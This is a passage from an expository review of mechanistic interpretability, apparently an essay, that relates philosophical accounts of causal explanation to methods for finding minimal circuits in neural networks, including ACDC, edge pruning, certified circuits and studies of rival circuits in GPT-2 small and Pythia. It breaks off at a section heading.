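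Craver and David Kaplan answered the critics in 2020. They hold that only relevant details improve an explanation, and that relevance depends on a contrast. If we ask why the window broke rather than staying whole, the relevant fact is that the stone hit it hard enough. If we ask why it broke into long shards rather than small blunt pieces, what matters is that the glass was not toughened, and we can probably leave out the stone's momentum.

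Siegel and Craver (2023), in *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations*, show that what an explanation may leave out depends on the question it answers. Their example is a balloon that pops after someone heats it with a hair dryer. The ideal gas law, which relates pressure, volume and temperature, helps explain why the balloon popped, even though it leaves out the molecules. But it cannot explain why gases expand when heated, because it only restates that fact more precisely. Someone who wants to know how the gas works needs some information about the molecules, though not all of it.

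Matej Kohár and Beate Krickel accept the appeal to contrasts but find Craver and Kaplan's version incomplete, partly because it does not say how to work out which details a contrast makes relevant. Krickel and colleagues describe their procedure with a neuron whose electrical signal always peaks at 30 millivolts rather than higher:

1. Find the mechanism that produces the 30-millivolt peak.
2. Find all the mechanisms that would produce a higher peak.
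3. Choose the one among them that is most similar to the actual mechanism.
4. List the differences between these two, and keep only the differences that separate the actual mechanism from every mechanism with a higher peak.

Without the last restriction, the list could include facts that distinguish a 30-millivolt peak from a 35-millivolt peak but not from a 70-millivolt one. Because no one could examine every possible mechanism, Krickel and colleagues present the procedure as an ideal. The procedure often leads to abstract answers, because very different mechanisms may share only an abstract property.

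Kohár and Krickel also argue that contrasts belong to our descriptions, not to the world. This is a problem for Craver and Kaplan, who think that mechanisms themselves explain, however anyone describes them. It is also hard to say where an explanation should stop, since each part of a mechanism has parts of its own. Kohár and Krickel would stop at the level where an intervention changes the phenomenon with the least effort, and Krickel and colleagues accept that this level may depend on the experimental tools available. Two laboratories with different tools could then disagree about which explanation is complete even if they agree about the mechanism.

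The choice of parts is also a problem. In *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, Franklin-Hall imagines a model that divides a neuron into four chunks along its length. A signal changes the state of the first chunk, which changes the second, and so on until the neuron releases its chemical messengers. Every causal claim in the model is true, and it has far fewer parts than the textbook account of membranes, channels and ions, but it is obviously a worse explanation. Franklin-Hall objects that mechanists have no rule that excludes it. A preference for few parts would favour it over the textbook account.

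### Two stones at once

Backup components in language models can mislead researchers who test for causes by removing one component at a time. Suppose Maya and Leo each throw a stone at a window, and both stones hit it at the same moment. Either stone alone would have broken the window, so this test would show that neither throw was necessary. Someone relying on it might wrongly conclude that the stones had nothing to do with the damage.

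J. L. Mackie's definition of a cause, from 1965, is useful here. Mackie noticed that what we call a cause is usually neither necessary nor sufficient by itself. A short circuit causes a house fire only if there is something flammable nearby, and houses also burn down for other reasons. He called such a cause an *INUS condition*, an **i**nsufficient but **n**ecessary part of an **u**nnecessary but **s**ufficient condition. Let M mean that Maya's stone hits hard enough, L that Leo's does, and F that the pane is fragile. The window breaks if

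(M and F) or (L and F)

or if some other sufficient combination occurs. M is insufficient without F, but it is a necessary part of the combination "M and F", which is sufficient for the breakage without being necessary for it. L has the same role in the other combination, so both throws are INUS conditions. However, for a condition to be the cause of one particular event, Mackie also required that no other sufficient combination be present. By that stricter standard, neither throw alone was the cause.

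Strevens's procedure descends from Mackie's ideas, and in this case its result depends on which statement we delete first. If we delete the one about Maya, we can no longer delete the one about Leo, so the explanation mentions only Leo; if we start with Leo, it mentions only Maya. Each result is a kernel, which Strevens considers a complete explanation of the event. But someone who knew only about Leo's throw would wrongly expect the window to stay intact if Leo had missed. Woodward wants explanations to answer questions about what would have happened in such cases, so he has reason to include both throws.

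A proportional explanation would be that at least one stone hit hard enough, with no mention of who threw it. Kohár and Krickel's procedure gives much the same explanation of why the pane broke rather than stayed whole. At least one impact was more than the pane could withstand, whereas no impact is in any case where it stays whole. To explain why the pane had two holes rather than one, they would have to mention both stones.

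The case is harder if Leo's stone arrives a moment after Maya's and flies through the empty frame. Only Maya's stone broke the window, but Leo's would have been enough, so careless deletion could remove Maya's throw from the explanation and keep Leo's. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry discusses a similar case with a bottle. To avoid counting the late throw as a cause, Strevens apparently has to say that the two throws are not close neighbours in physical terms, even if the stones have the same mass and velocity and nearly the same path. According to the entry, such judgements need a more principled basis. In practice, we would look at what happened between the throws and the breakage, particularly which stone hit intact glass. Knowing whether each stone alone would break the window does not help, because either would.

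### The smallest mechanism or only the relevant detail

| Account | Advice when each of two stones is sufficient | What it recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Strevens | Either throw gives a complete explanation | A minimal set of statements for each sufficient cause |
| Mackie | Both throws are INUS conditions | Minimal sufficient combinations, including the alternatives |
| Woodward's what-if test | Include both throws | Everything whose change could alter the outcome |
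| Proportionality | At least one stone hit hard enough | Removal of irrelevant detail |
| Batterman and Rice | Show that the source of the blow makes no difference | Removal of irrelevant detail, with proof of irrelevance |
| Craver and Kaplan | It depends on the contrast | Removal of detail irrelevant to the contrast |

Strevens comes closest to recommending the smallest mechanism, but deleting a statement about a component is different from ablating the component. Deleting the statement about Leo leaves open what Leo does, so the remaining statements must entail that the window breaks whatever he does. They do, because an extra stone cannot keep the window from breaking. A sufficiency test requires only that the behaviour survive one particular setting of everything outside the circuit.

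The two procedures give different results for the six-node "exclusive or" network of Hadad and colleagues. The node that computes x₂ still gives the correct output when the other five are set to zero, but in the intact network those five are active, and flipping the value of any one of them flips the output. Woodward would therefore count all six nodes as causes. Strevens could not leave out the other five, though he could replace their individual values with the weaker statement that they cancel. The one-node circuit explains the intact network's output only to someone who already assumes that they cancel.

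## Minimal circuits and how they are found

Anyone who trims a circuit needs a rule for when to stop. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which described a circuit of 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small, proposed three criteria for a good circuit. Other researchers have since adopted, tightened and criticised them.

### Three criteria for one circuit

The task is to complete sentences such as "Anna and Tom went out, and Tom gave the keys to". The answer is Anna, the indirect object, and a simple procedure can find it by listing the names, crossing out any that occurs twice, and outputting the one that remains. Language models give every possible next token a raw score, called a *logit*, and then convert these scores into probabilities. Wang and colleagues measured performance by subtracting the wrong name's logit from the right name's. The difference averaged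 3.56 over 100,000 sentences. A difference of 3.56 makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

Wang and colleagues found the circuit by working backwards from the output. For each head, they replaced its direct contribution to the output with its contribution on a sentence about three unrelated people, and measured the change in the logit difference. Three heads copy the right name to the output. They then looked for the heads that influence those three, and so on back through the network. Some of the 26 heads detect the repeated name, others steer the copying heads away from it, two lower the right answer's score, and eight are backups for the copying heads.

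To run the circuit alone, they replaced the output of every other head with its average over sentences with three unrelated names. They left all the MLPs in place. The model prefers the wrong name when every MLP after the first is removed, so the count of 26 heads omits parts that the behaviour needs.

Let M be the full model, C the circuit, and F(C) the average logit difference when C runs with all other heads ablated. C∖K is the circuit without the set of heads K. The criteria are:

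- *Faithfulness*: |F(M) − F(C)| is small.
- *Completeness*: |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| is small for every set K of heads in C.
- *Minimality*: for every head v in C, there is a set K of other heads in C for which |F(C∖(K∪{v})) − F(C∖K)| is large.

A circuit is complete if removing any set of its heads affects the circuit and the full model alike. Suppose a model contains two identical circuits, C₁ and C₂, and either is enough for the behaviour. C₁ is faithful but not complete, because removing all its heads leaves an empty circuit, while the model still produces the behaviour through C₂. A complete circuit has to include both. But then removing any single head makes no difference, because the other circuit still produces the behaviour. The minimality criterion therefore allows a set K of other heads to be removed before a head is tested. If K is C₂, removing any essential head from C₁ destroys the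 behaviour, so that head counts as necessary even though the intact circuit works without it.

The 26-head circuit did well on faithfulness, scoring 87% of the model's score, a difference of 0.46. Every head also met the minimality criterion at a threshold of 1% of the model's score, though some only just. Removing either of two backup heads changed the logit difference only from 0.45 to 0.41, even after Wang and colleagues had removed a large set of other heads. The circuit was weakest on completeness. It differed little from the model when the sets K were random or were whole classes of heads, but a search for bad cases found differences of up to 3.09.

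The criteria can favor different circuits. Wang and colleagues also tried a simpler circuit of 13 heads, which left out the backups and the two heads that make the right answer less likely. Its score was within 0.1 of the model's, so it was both smaller and more faithful than the 26-head circuit. However, it did much worse than the model when whole classes of heads were removed. Completeness is therefore the main reason to prefer the 26-head circuit.

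Niels and Iván, in *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics*, point out that these formulas can give odd results. In one of their toy networks, node A does the task by itself, and two other nodes always output −1 and +1, which cancel. All three nodes together meet the minimality criterion, because removing either constant node makes the sum wrong, yet A alone is also faithful, complete and minimal. If we merge the two constant nodes into one, the computation stays the same, but removing the merged node makes no difference, so the full network no longer counts as minimal.

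### Four strengths of minimality

Hadad and colleagues distinguish four strengths of minimality, which their six-node "exclusive or" network illustrates. Its nodes are v₁ = x₂, v₂ = v₃ = x₁, v₄ = v₅ = x₁⊕x₂ and v₆ = 0. A circuit is faithful here if, like the whole network, it outputs x₂ for all four inputs when the nodes outside it are set to zero.

| Strength | Requirement for a faithful circuit | Example | Why the example is no stronger |
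|---|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one particular node breaks it | {v₁, v₆} | Removing v₆ does no harm |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single node breaks it | {v₁, v₂, v₃} | Removing v₂ and v₃ together does no harm |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any set of nodes breaks it | {v₂, v₄} | {v₁} is smaller |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer nodes | {v₁} | This is the strongest form |

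Each kind of minimality implies the weaker kinds above it. Hadad and colleagues use {v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅} as their example of quasi-minimality, but this circuit is also locally minimal, because removing any one of its five nodes breaks it.

The minimality criterion of Wang and colleagues does not fit anywhere on this scale. The two interchangeable circuits C₁ and C₂ together satisfy it, but their union is not even quasi-minimal, because no single removal breaks the behaviour. Conversely, {v₁, v₆} is quasi-minimal but fails their criterion, because removing v₆ makes no difference, whatever else has been removed. The word "minimal" can therefore have incompatible meanings in two papers. Completeness also conflicts directly with local minimality, because a circuit that includes a full set of backups has parts that we can remove one at a time without harm.

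### Removing parts one at a time

The common procedure, *greedy removal*, is to delete components one at a time. Researchers usually list the components from the output back to the input. In one pass, they remove each component in turn and put it back if the remaining circuit is unfaithful without it.

Automatic Circuit Discovery (ACDC), which Conmy and colleagues introduced in 2023, removes an edge from a transformer if doing so changes the model's output probabilities by less than a chosen threshold. The order of removal matters because removing one edge can make another indispensable.

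Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, describe a much faster search for a quasi-minimal circuit. It starts by removing the first half of the list of components. If the rest is faithful, it next tries removing the first three quarters; if not, it tries only the first quarter. The search keeps halving the gap between the largest number of removals known to be safe and the smallest number known to be harmful. When these differ by one, the next component is a breaking point, so the remaining circuit is quasi-minimal.

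The procedures differ greatly in how many checks they need. ACDC searches a graph of GPT-2 small with 32,491 edges, which is finer than the one in which Senthil Kumar counted 2,041 edges.

| Procedure | Checks for n components | Checks for the 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary search | About log₂n | About 15 | Ends with a quasi-minimal circuit |
| One greedy pass | n | 32,491 | Reaches a quasi-minimal circuit at some point |
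| Greedy passes until nothing changes | Up to n(n + 1)/2 | Up to about 528 million | Ends with a locally minimal circuit |

None of these guarantees is strong. In the six-node network, greedy removal discards only v₆, whatever the order, because removing any other node changes the output. It ends with five nodes although one is enough, and further passes don't help. Binary search can do better because it removes several nodes at once. If the list runs from v₆ to v₁, the search removes v₆, v₅ and v₄ together, finds that it cannot also remove v₃, and returns {v₁, v₂, v₃} after two checks. But if the list starts with v₁, the search cannot remove anything and returns all six nodes.

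*Edge pruning*, which Bhaskar and colleagues introduced in 2024, evaluates all edges together instead of testing them one by one. It gives each edge a weight between 0 and 1 and tunes the weights by gradient descent, with a penalty for keeping edges. In principle, this can discard v₂ and v₃ as a pair, but it doesn't guarantee any of the four strengths.

### When adding parts does no harm

Hadad and colleagues prove that one greedy pass ends with a subset-minimal circuit if faithfulness is *monotonic*, meaning that adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. Suppose the pass ended with a circuit C that contained a smaller faithful circuit C′. Take any component in C but not in C′. When the pass tried removing that component, everything in C′ was still present, so by monotonicity the remaining circuit was faithful. The pass would therefore have removed the component,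 which contradicts its being in C.

Ordinary faithfulness tests are not monotonic, because adding components to a faithful circuit can make it unfaithful. In the six-node network, {v₁} is faithful but {v₁, v₂} is not. The same happens in GPT-2 small if we call a circuit faithful when its score is within 0.2 of the model's. The 13-head circuit passes, but adding the other 13 heads makes it fail.

Hadad and colleagues obtain monotonicity by making the test stricter. They require the circuit to agree with the model, within a tolerance, whatever values the components outside the circuit take on any input in a chosen region, rather than only when those components are set to zero or an average. This agreement must hold for every input in a second region contained in the first. Adding a component to the circuit then only removes a source of disturbance. This test is closer to Strevens's rule than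 an ordinary sufficiency test is, because the circuit has to guarantee the outcome whatever the other components do.

Their proof needs the demanding assumption that any mixture of values from different inputs can also occur on a single input. The six-node network violates it, because v₂ and v₃ are always equal. If we allow mixtures anyway, v₂ can be 1 while v₃ is 0, which flips the output, so the circuit {v₁} fails. The smallest circuit that passes this test is {v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅}, while the smallest under zero ablation has only one node.

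### Blocking sets

Even a subset-minimal circuit may be larger than necessary. To find a cardinally minimal one, Hadad and colleagues use *blocking sets*, which are sets of components whose removal from the full network breaks the behaviour. If a behaviour needs component a and at least one of b and c, then {a} and {b, c} are blocking sets.

If faithfulness is monotonic, every faithful circuit contains at least one member of every blocking set. Otherwise, removing some blocking set would leave the whole circuit intact, and by monotonicity the remaining network would be faithful, so that set would not be blocking. Conversely, if a circuit is unfaithful, the components outside it form a blocking set, and the circuit contains none of that set's members. The smallest faithful circuit is therefore the smallest set that contains a member of every blocking set, which in the example is {a, b} or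 {a, c}. Likewise, the smallest blocking set, {a}, is the smallest set that contains a member of every faithful circuit.

The algorithm looks for blocking sets of one component, then two, then three. After each round, it computes the smallest set that includes at least one member of every blocking set found so far. If that set is faithful, it is cardinally minimal. If not, its size is a lower bound on the size of any faithful circuit. Researchers had already used a similar method to find the smallest set of input features that determines a single prediction.

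Hadad and colleagues tried this on 50 images of handwritten digits and a network of 31 neurons, searching only for blocking sets of up to three neurons. Some circuits from a greedy pass matched the lower bound in size, which proves that no smaller circuit would work. Computing the smallest such set is a hard problem in general, though modern solvers often manage it. The number of candidate sets also grows quickly. The 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small form about 5.7 trillion triples.

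### Certified circuits

Researchers usually check a circuit's faithfulness on a finite sample of inputs. Hadad and colleagues compared this with software that can prove a circuit faithful for infinitely many inputs. For each circuit, they ran two versions of a greedy pass on a batch of three images. The ordinary version checked only those images. The certified version required a proof that the circuit's output stays close to the model's under every small change to the pixels of any of the three. In both versions, they ablated the missing components to zero. They measured circuit size in neurons for the digit network and in filters, a kind of image-processing unit, for the others.

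| Task | Components in the network | Average size, sampled | Average size, certified | Sampled circuits faithful to all nearby images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 72 | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 31 | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 48 | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% |
| Aircraft taxiing (TaxiNet) | 8 | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% |

The certified circuits were between 2% and 26% larger than the sampled ones, and most of the sampled circuits failed on nearby images. Greedy removal on three images had evidently discarded parts that the network needs for almost identical images, so the sampled circuits were smaller partly because they had been tested too little. But certification took an average of 3 to 50 minutes per circuit, compared with less than a second for sampling.

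In another experiment, Hadad and colleagues varied the values of the components outside the circuit instead of the images. The certified circuits were generally no larger than the uncertified ones, and on the digits they were smaller, with 17.0 neurons against 20.0 for uncertified circuits under zero ablation and 19.2 under mean ablation. Between a third and two thirds of the uncertified circuits passed the stricter test, depending on the network and the ablation.

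On the CIFAR-10 network, though, all three methods kept about 65 of the 72 filters. About 17 had been enough in the first experiment, which also used zero ablation, so a circuit's size evidently depends heavily on the test's settings. These networks are tiny compared with language models, and current verification software can't provide such proofs for the largest models.

### How hard the smallest circuit is to find

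Adolfi and colleagues show that better algorithms can help only to a limited extent. They prove that it is *NP-complete* to decide whether a multilayer perceptron has a circuit of at most u neurons that gives the same output as the full network on one particular input. An algorithm that always solved this problem in time polynomial in the size of the network would imply that every problem whose solutions are quick to check has a polynomial-time algorithm, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

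The problem is harder still if the circuit has to match the network on every possible input, because even checking a proposed circuit may then be infeasible. Adolfi and colleagues show that, on standard assumptions, no efficient algorithm can always come within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest circuit. Counting the sufficient circuits is also intractable, so researchers have no general way to know whether the one they found is rare or one of millions.

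Finding a circuit becomes easy if a researcher will accept a quasi-minimal one, which has at least one essential part but may have many superfluous ones. Adolfi and colleagues think this explains the mixed record of ACDC. Because ACDC runs in polynomial time, it is unlikely to solve the hard problem of finding minimal circuits in general, but it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal ones. These may also stop matching the model on untested inputs.

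These hardness results concern the worst case, and trained networks might have a structure that makes small circuits easy to find. Adolfi and colleagues accept this possibility but think the experiments so far are evidence against it. They also note that the problem for a single input can be translated into a standard logic problem that has good solvers. Without such a solver or a lower bound from blocking sets, a circuit described as the smallest is usually just the smallest anyone has found.

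### Tests of published circuits

Shi and colleagues tested six circuits that other researchers had described. Two came from transformers compiled from short programs, so the correct circuits were known in advance. The other four came from trained transformers: the name-completion circuit of Wang and colleagues, a circuit for the rule that a war cannot end before it began, an *induction* circuit that repeats a continuation from earlier in the text, and a *docstring* circuit that predicts the next variable name in a program's documentation.

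They used three strict tests:

- *Equivalence*: on a random example, the circuit should outperform the model about half of the time, with a tolerance of 10 percentage points.
- *Independence*: once the circuit is gone, the performance of what remains should be statistically unrelated to the full model's performance.
- *Minimality*: removing any edge of the circuit should matter more than removing a useless edge.

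The minimality test needs a baseline for the effect of removing an unnecessary edge. To get one, Shi and colleagues added random paths, which they assumed were unnecessary, to the circuit and measured the effect of removing an edge from these paths. They repeated this 10,000 times for each of the two circuits in GPT-2 small.

Both circuits from compiled programs passed all three tests, so the standard can be met, although a network compiled from a short program may well be tidier than a trained one. Of the two circuits from small toy transformers, the induction circuit passed the tests of independence and minimality, and the docstring circuit passed only the minimality test. The two circuits from GPT-2 small failed all three. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the edges from the name-completion circuit and about 50% from the war circuit with little effect on faithfulness. This is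 compatible with the finding by Wang and colleagues that each head in their circuit matters, because a necessary head can have unnecessary edges, and because Wang and colleagues could remove other heads before testing each one.

A circuit can also pass the equivalence or independence test because there is too little data to detect a difference, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often this happens.

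A circuit that fails these tests can still be informative. Shi and colleagues also compared the circuits with random subgraphs of various sizes. The two circuits from GPT-2 small were significantly more faithful than random subgraphs with 90% of the model's edges, which usually lack something essential. Removing any of the four circuits from its model also did more damage than removing an equally large random set of edges from the rest of the model. These results are good evidence that the circuits contain important parts of the network, but much weaker evidence that their boundaries are correct.

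### Scoring circuits at every size

A researcher who reports one circuit has to choose how much faithfulness to give up for a smaller size. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Mueller and colleagues introduced in *MIB* (2025), avoids that choice by scoring discovery methods instead of single circuits. Researchers submit either circuits of several sizes or an importance score for every component, from which the benchmark can build circuits of any size (*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, 2025). The benchmark plots faithfulness against circuit size and takes the area under the curve. If one method reached 90% faithfulness with 2% of a model's edges and another needed 20%, the first would have the larger area, provided their curves were otherwise alike.

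This is a fair way to compare methods on the same model and task, but it is less informative about whether small circuits exist. If a behaviour depends on most of the network, even a perfect method will have low faithfulness at small sizes. A good score also does not show that any circuit on the curve is minimal, even in the weakest of the four senses, because the benchmark does not require checking that each component is needed.

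In the 2025 shared task, a public competition based on this benchmark, entrants did particularly well when they combined the results of several discovery methods or filtered out components whose contributions to the behaviour were unstable. The success of filtering suggests that some components look important only because of the examples a researcher happened to use.

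## Whether there is one smallest circuit, and what distributed computation implies

A researcher who found a smallest circuit would still have to check the second and third premises of the case for minimality, which are that the circuit has no equally good rivals and that the intact model uses it. Researchers can check exhaustively for rivals only in very small networks.

### Rival explanations in toy networks

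In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained small multilayer perceptrons on Boolean functions and searched them exhaustively. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, computed "exclusive or" perfectly.

They searched in two directions. Starting from the network, they listed its subgraphs, kept those that reproduced its output on every input, and looked for logic gates that each subgraph's neurons could be computing. Starting from an algorithm, they looked for neurons that could hold its intermediate values. More than one algorithm is possible, since a program can compute "exclusive or" by checking whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are, or by checking for each input whether it is the only 1. To test a match, they changed an intermediate value in the algorithm, made the corresponding change in the neurons, and checked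 whether the outputs still agreed.

Both searches found more than one explanation. Several circuits reproduced the network perfectly, and one circuit could have several valid interpretations. More than one algorithm scored perfectly on the intervention test, and the same algorithm fitted several sets of neurons.

Two explanations can be compatible if they answer different questions or describe a system at different levels of detail. Méloux and colleagues excluded such cases by fixing both the behaviour and the kind of explanation, so the rival explanations they found disagree about what the network computes on the way to its answer, or where. But they counted all perfect circuits, not only the smallest, so their result does not strictly refute the second premise. It does show that a perfect score on the standard tests is no evidence that a circuit is unique. Méloux and colleagues suggest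 that someone who only wants to predict or control a network may not need a unique explanation. Rival explanations are a greater concern for someone who wants to know how the network reaches its answers.

### Two circuits for one task

GPT-2 small is far too large for an exhaustive search, so Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched it for rivals deliberately. They used the name-completion task and a method similar to edge pruning, in which every edge has an adjustable probability of staying in the circuit. The search minimises a sum of four terms:

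L = L_fidelity + λ_s L_sparsity + λ_c L_complete + λ_o L_overlap

The first term is high when the circuit gets answers wrong, the second when it has many edges, and the third when the rest of the model can still do the task without it. The fourth is the overlap penalty. If R is a circuit from an earlier run, p_e is the current probability of keeping edge e, and |E| is the number of edges in the model, then

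L_overlap = (1/|E|) Σ p_e, summed over the edges e in R.

The λs set how much each term matters. Chen and colleagues set every edge outside the circuit to zero, which is a demanding test because the circuit gets no help from average or borrowed activations. They found two circuits that pass it:

| | Circuit A | Circuit B |
|---|---|---|
| Edges | 1,158 | 1,289 |
| Accuracy of the circuit alone | 100% | 100% |
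| Accuracy of the model without the circuit | 46.2% | 45.8% |

An answer counts as correct if the right name is more probable than the wrong one, so guessing would score 50%. The circuits share 96 of the 2,351 edges that appear in at least one of them, an overlap of 4.1%. Two random sets of the same sizes would share about 46 edges, an overlap of 1.9%. On eight other test sets, mostly about English grammar, pairs of circuits overlapped by 5.1% to 11.0%, and every circuit scored at least 91%.

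In the last row of the table, the model without A does no better than guessing, although it still has 1,193 of B's 1,289 edges. If A and B were independent mechanisms, the model could still use B after losing A. Either the 96 shared edges are essential, or the many other edges that remain interfere with B. A and B are therefore each sufficient alone, but neither works as a backup for the other in the full model.

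Chen and colleagues then ran the search 20 times. The circuits averaged about 929 edges and 99.6% accuracy, and only 11 edges appeared in all of them. Without the overlap penalty, 20 runs from different random starting points had 20 edges in common. They conclude that the runs do not converge on a common core. But the shared edges are equally good evidence that the runs do converge, because 20 random sets of 929 edges would almost certainly have no edge in common, and the 11 edges score over 90% by themselves.

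### Three edges

Within those 11 edges, Chen and colleagues found three that score 86.7% on their own. These edges form a single chain from the input to the first MLP, then to one attention head in layer 10, then to the output. The size of "the smallest circuit" therefore depends heavily on the accuracy a researcher demands. Three edges are enough for 86%, while the smallest circuit that reached 100% in the 20 runs has 690.

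To see whether the model needs the three edges, Chen and colleagues removed them from the full model in every combination:

| Edges removed from the full model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100.0% |
| Input to MLP | 99.9% |
| MLP to head | 99.9% |
| Head to output | 99.8% |
| MLP to head, head to output | 31.6% |
| Input to MLP, head to output | 31.4% |
| Input to MLP, MLP to head | 31.3% |
| All three | 31.2% |

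No single edge is necessary, but when any two are removed, the model usually ranks the wrong name higher. This is odd because cutting one edge already breaks the chain. The damage from the second cut must therefore come through other routes that include these edges. For example, the head also feeds the components after it, and the first MLP feeds nearly everything.

Chen and colleagues conclude that no component is indispensable, which is right for each edge individually but less clear for the three edges as a group. When they barred the search from using any of the three, it found no circuit with more than 80% accuracy. It did find sparse, accurate circuits once they split the task by word order, but the split makes the task easier. The answer is always the first name in one half and the second name in the other, so a circuit could use position to answer correctly without detecting which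 name occurs twice.

### The argument from counting

Chen and colleagues also argue that we should expect rival circuits because there are so many subgraphs. The proof has five steps:

1. Assume that each edge adds a fixed amount to the model's output scores. A circuit's scores are then a baseline plus the sum of its edges' contributions.
2. Record m scores on each of N prompts, so that each circuit corresponds to a list of D = Nm numbers. Divide the range of each number into steps of size δ. If no contribution is larger than B, the lists for circuits with s edges fall into at most K = (⌈2sB/δ⌉ + 1)^D boxes.
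3. A model with E edges has C(E, s) circuits of s edges, where C(E, s) is the number of ways to choose s things from E. If this number exceeds K, at least two circuits fall into the same box, and their scores differ by at most δ.
4. If the number of circuits exceeds K by a large enough factor, some pair in the same box also has few edges in common.
5. If the scores of both circuits are closer to the full model's than half the gap between its top two scores, both give the same answers as the model.

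The argument relies on strong assumptions. The first step ignores the model's normalisation layers and treats the effects of edges as additive, although later components depend on the outputs of earlier ones. The fifth step also does not follow from the fourth alone. Counting shows that two circuits are close to each other, but both could be far from the model, so Chen and colleagues have to assume that they are close to it.

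There may also be too few circuits for the proof to work. In the proof, each edge is the output of one head or MLP, so GPT-2 small has 12 × 13 = 156 edges and fewer than 2¹⁵⁶ circuits of any given size. If we record only the scores of the two names on 100 prompts, D is 200 and K is at least 2²⁰⁰, so the third step guarantees nothing. The finer graph with 32,491 edges has many more circuits, but Chen and colleagues do not check the condition for it. Their experiments are much better evidence of rival circuits than the theorem.

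### Seventy-five circuits and one computation

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) reach a seemingly opposite conclusion in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, although Jingcheng Niu worked on both papers. They studied five models from Pythia, a family of open language models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. In the copying task, a prompt contains five unrelated words, a sixth word, ten distracting words and then the first five again, and the model should continue with the sixth.

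They built prompts from words in four frequency bands, from rare to common, plus a fifth condition that mixed all four. They drew three sets of prompts for each condition and ran ACDC on each, which gave 5 × 5 × 3 = 75 circuits. The circuits differed a good deal. In the largest model, two circuits shared 38.5% of their edges on average if they came from the same condition and 36.6% if they came from different ones. The difference is small but statistically reliable, and a researcher might take it as evidence that the model uses a separate mechanism to copy rare words.

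Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this in several ways. In one test, they took the edges common to all five conditions and added those found only in one condition's circuits. The added edges improved accuracy on the other conditions by 81% to 97% as much as on the condition they came from. If they were specialised, they should have helped mainly on that condition's words.

They also tested shared edges alone. The edges common to all five conditions recovered 71% of the full circuit's accuracy in the smallest model but only 14% in the largest. The edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% in the models above 70 million parameters. "Core" describes this larger set only loosely, since a given circuit may lack some of its edges.

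In a third test, they replaced the model's internal state at the last word with its state on a prompt from another frequency band. In the four larger models, the output followed the substituted state at least 94% of the time, almost the same rate as when the state came from the same band. This is limited evidence of a shared computation, because the swap worked best in late layers (the last layer in two of the four models), where the state already largely contains the answer.

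A test that finds no specialisation is informative only if it would have detected specialisation had there been any. To check this, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. After one cue, the model had to copy from the prompt, and after another it had to ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table. In six of the ten, direct ablations confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and table lookup on MLPs. The same pipeline now found specialisation. Circuits for the same rule shared 79% of their edges, circuits for different rules shared 21%, and edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. So the tests can detect separate mechanisms, at least when the separation is this clean and the models are this small.

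Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that different subgraphs can implement the same computation, and that ACDC returns one of many equivalent subgraphs. They distinguish three possible reasons for this: the search is unstable, the model has several equally good small subgraphs, or it has several separate pathways. Their evidence supports the first two but does not settle the third. A smaller study of subject-verb agreement also found circuits that differed in structure but worked on one another's inputs.

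### Whether the two results conflict

The studies differ in almost every choice that could affect how many circuits a researcher finds.

| | Chen and colleagues | Bayat Makou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main task | Completing a sentence with the right name | Copying a word from earlier in the prompt |
| Main model | GPT-2 small | Five Pythia models |
| Replacement for missing edges | Zero | Values from a corrupted prompt |
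| Penalty for overlap | Yes | No |
| What the search preserves | The right name beats the wrong one | The model's probabilities for all next tokens |
| Overlap between two circuits | 4.1% with the penalty, 18.5% without | 37% to 79% on average, depending on the model |

Some of Chen and colleagues' experiments show how much these choices matter. When they ran edge pruning on the name task and required only the right answer, the least similar pair of circuits overlapped by 6.4%. When the circuits had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next token, the lowest overlap was 34%. They suspect that the stricter goal causes pruning to keep edges that have little to do with the task. Still, there seem to be fewer alternative circuits when a circuit has to reproduce more of the model's output.

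The ablation method matters too. Chen and colleagues ran ACDC several times, changing only the order in which it visited the heads within each layer. When they ablated with borrowed activations, the circuits averaged 353 edges, and 174 edges appeared in all of them. When they ablated with zeros, the circuits averaged 2,195 edges, but only 302 appeared in all of them.

The papers also count mechanisms at different levels. Chen and colleagues count two circuits with different edges as two mechanisms, while Bayat Makou and colleagues count them as one if they do the same thing on the same inputs. These claims are compatible because two sets of edges can connect mostly the same components. A and B share 64% of their nodes, though chance alone would give about 54% because each contains about 70% of all nodes. When Bayat Makou and colleagues kept every outgoing connection of the components in the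 largest Pythia model's strict core, instead of only the selected edges, accuracy rose by 85 percentage points. Counting components could therefore give one circuit where counting edges gives many.

At a higher level still, the copying circuits share a known two-step algorithm. Some heads record at each word which word came before it, and *induction heads* use this record to find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy the word that followed it. Between 85% and 100% of this mechanism lies in the strict core. Chen and colleagues do not test whether A and B go through the same intermediate steps, so they might be two mechanisms or two partial descriptions of one. Swapping internal states between A and B while each runs alone would help to decide which.

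The second premise is therefore false, or at least unsupported, if the parts are edges. It may still be true of algorithms, but then the unique thing is an algorithm rather than a smallest set of parts.

### Sufficient but not in use

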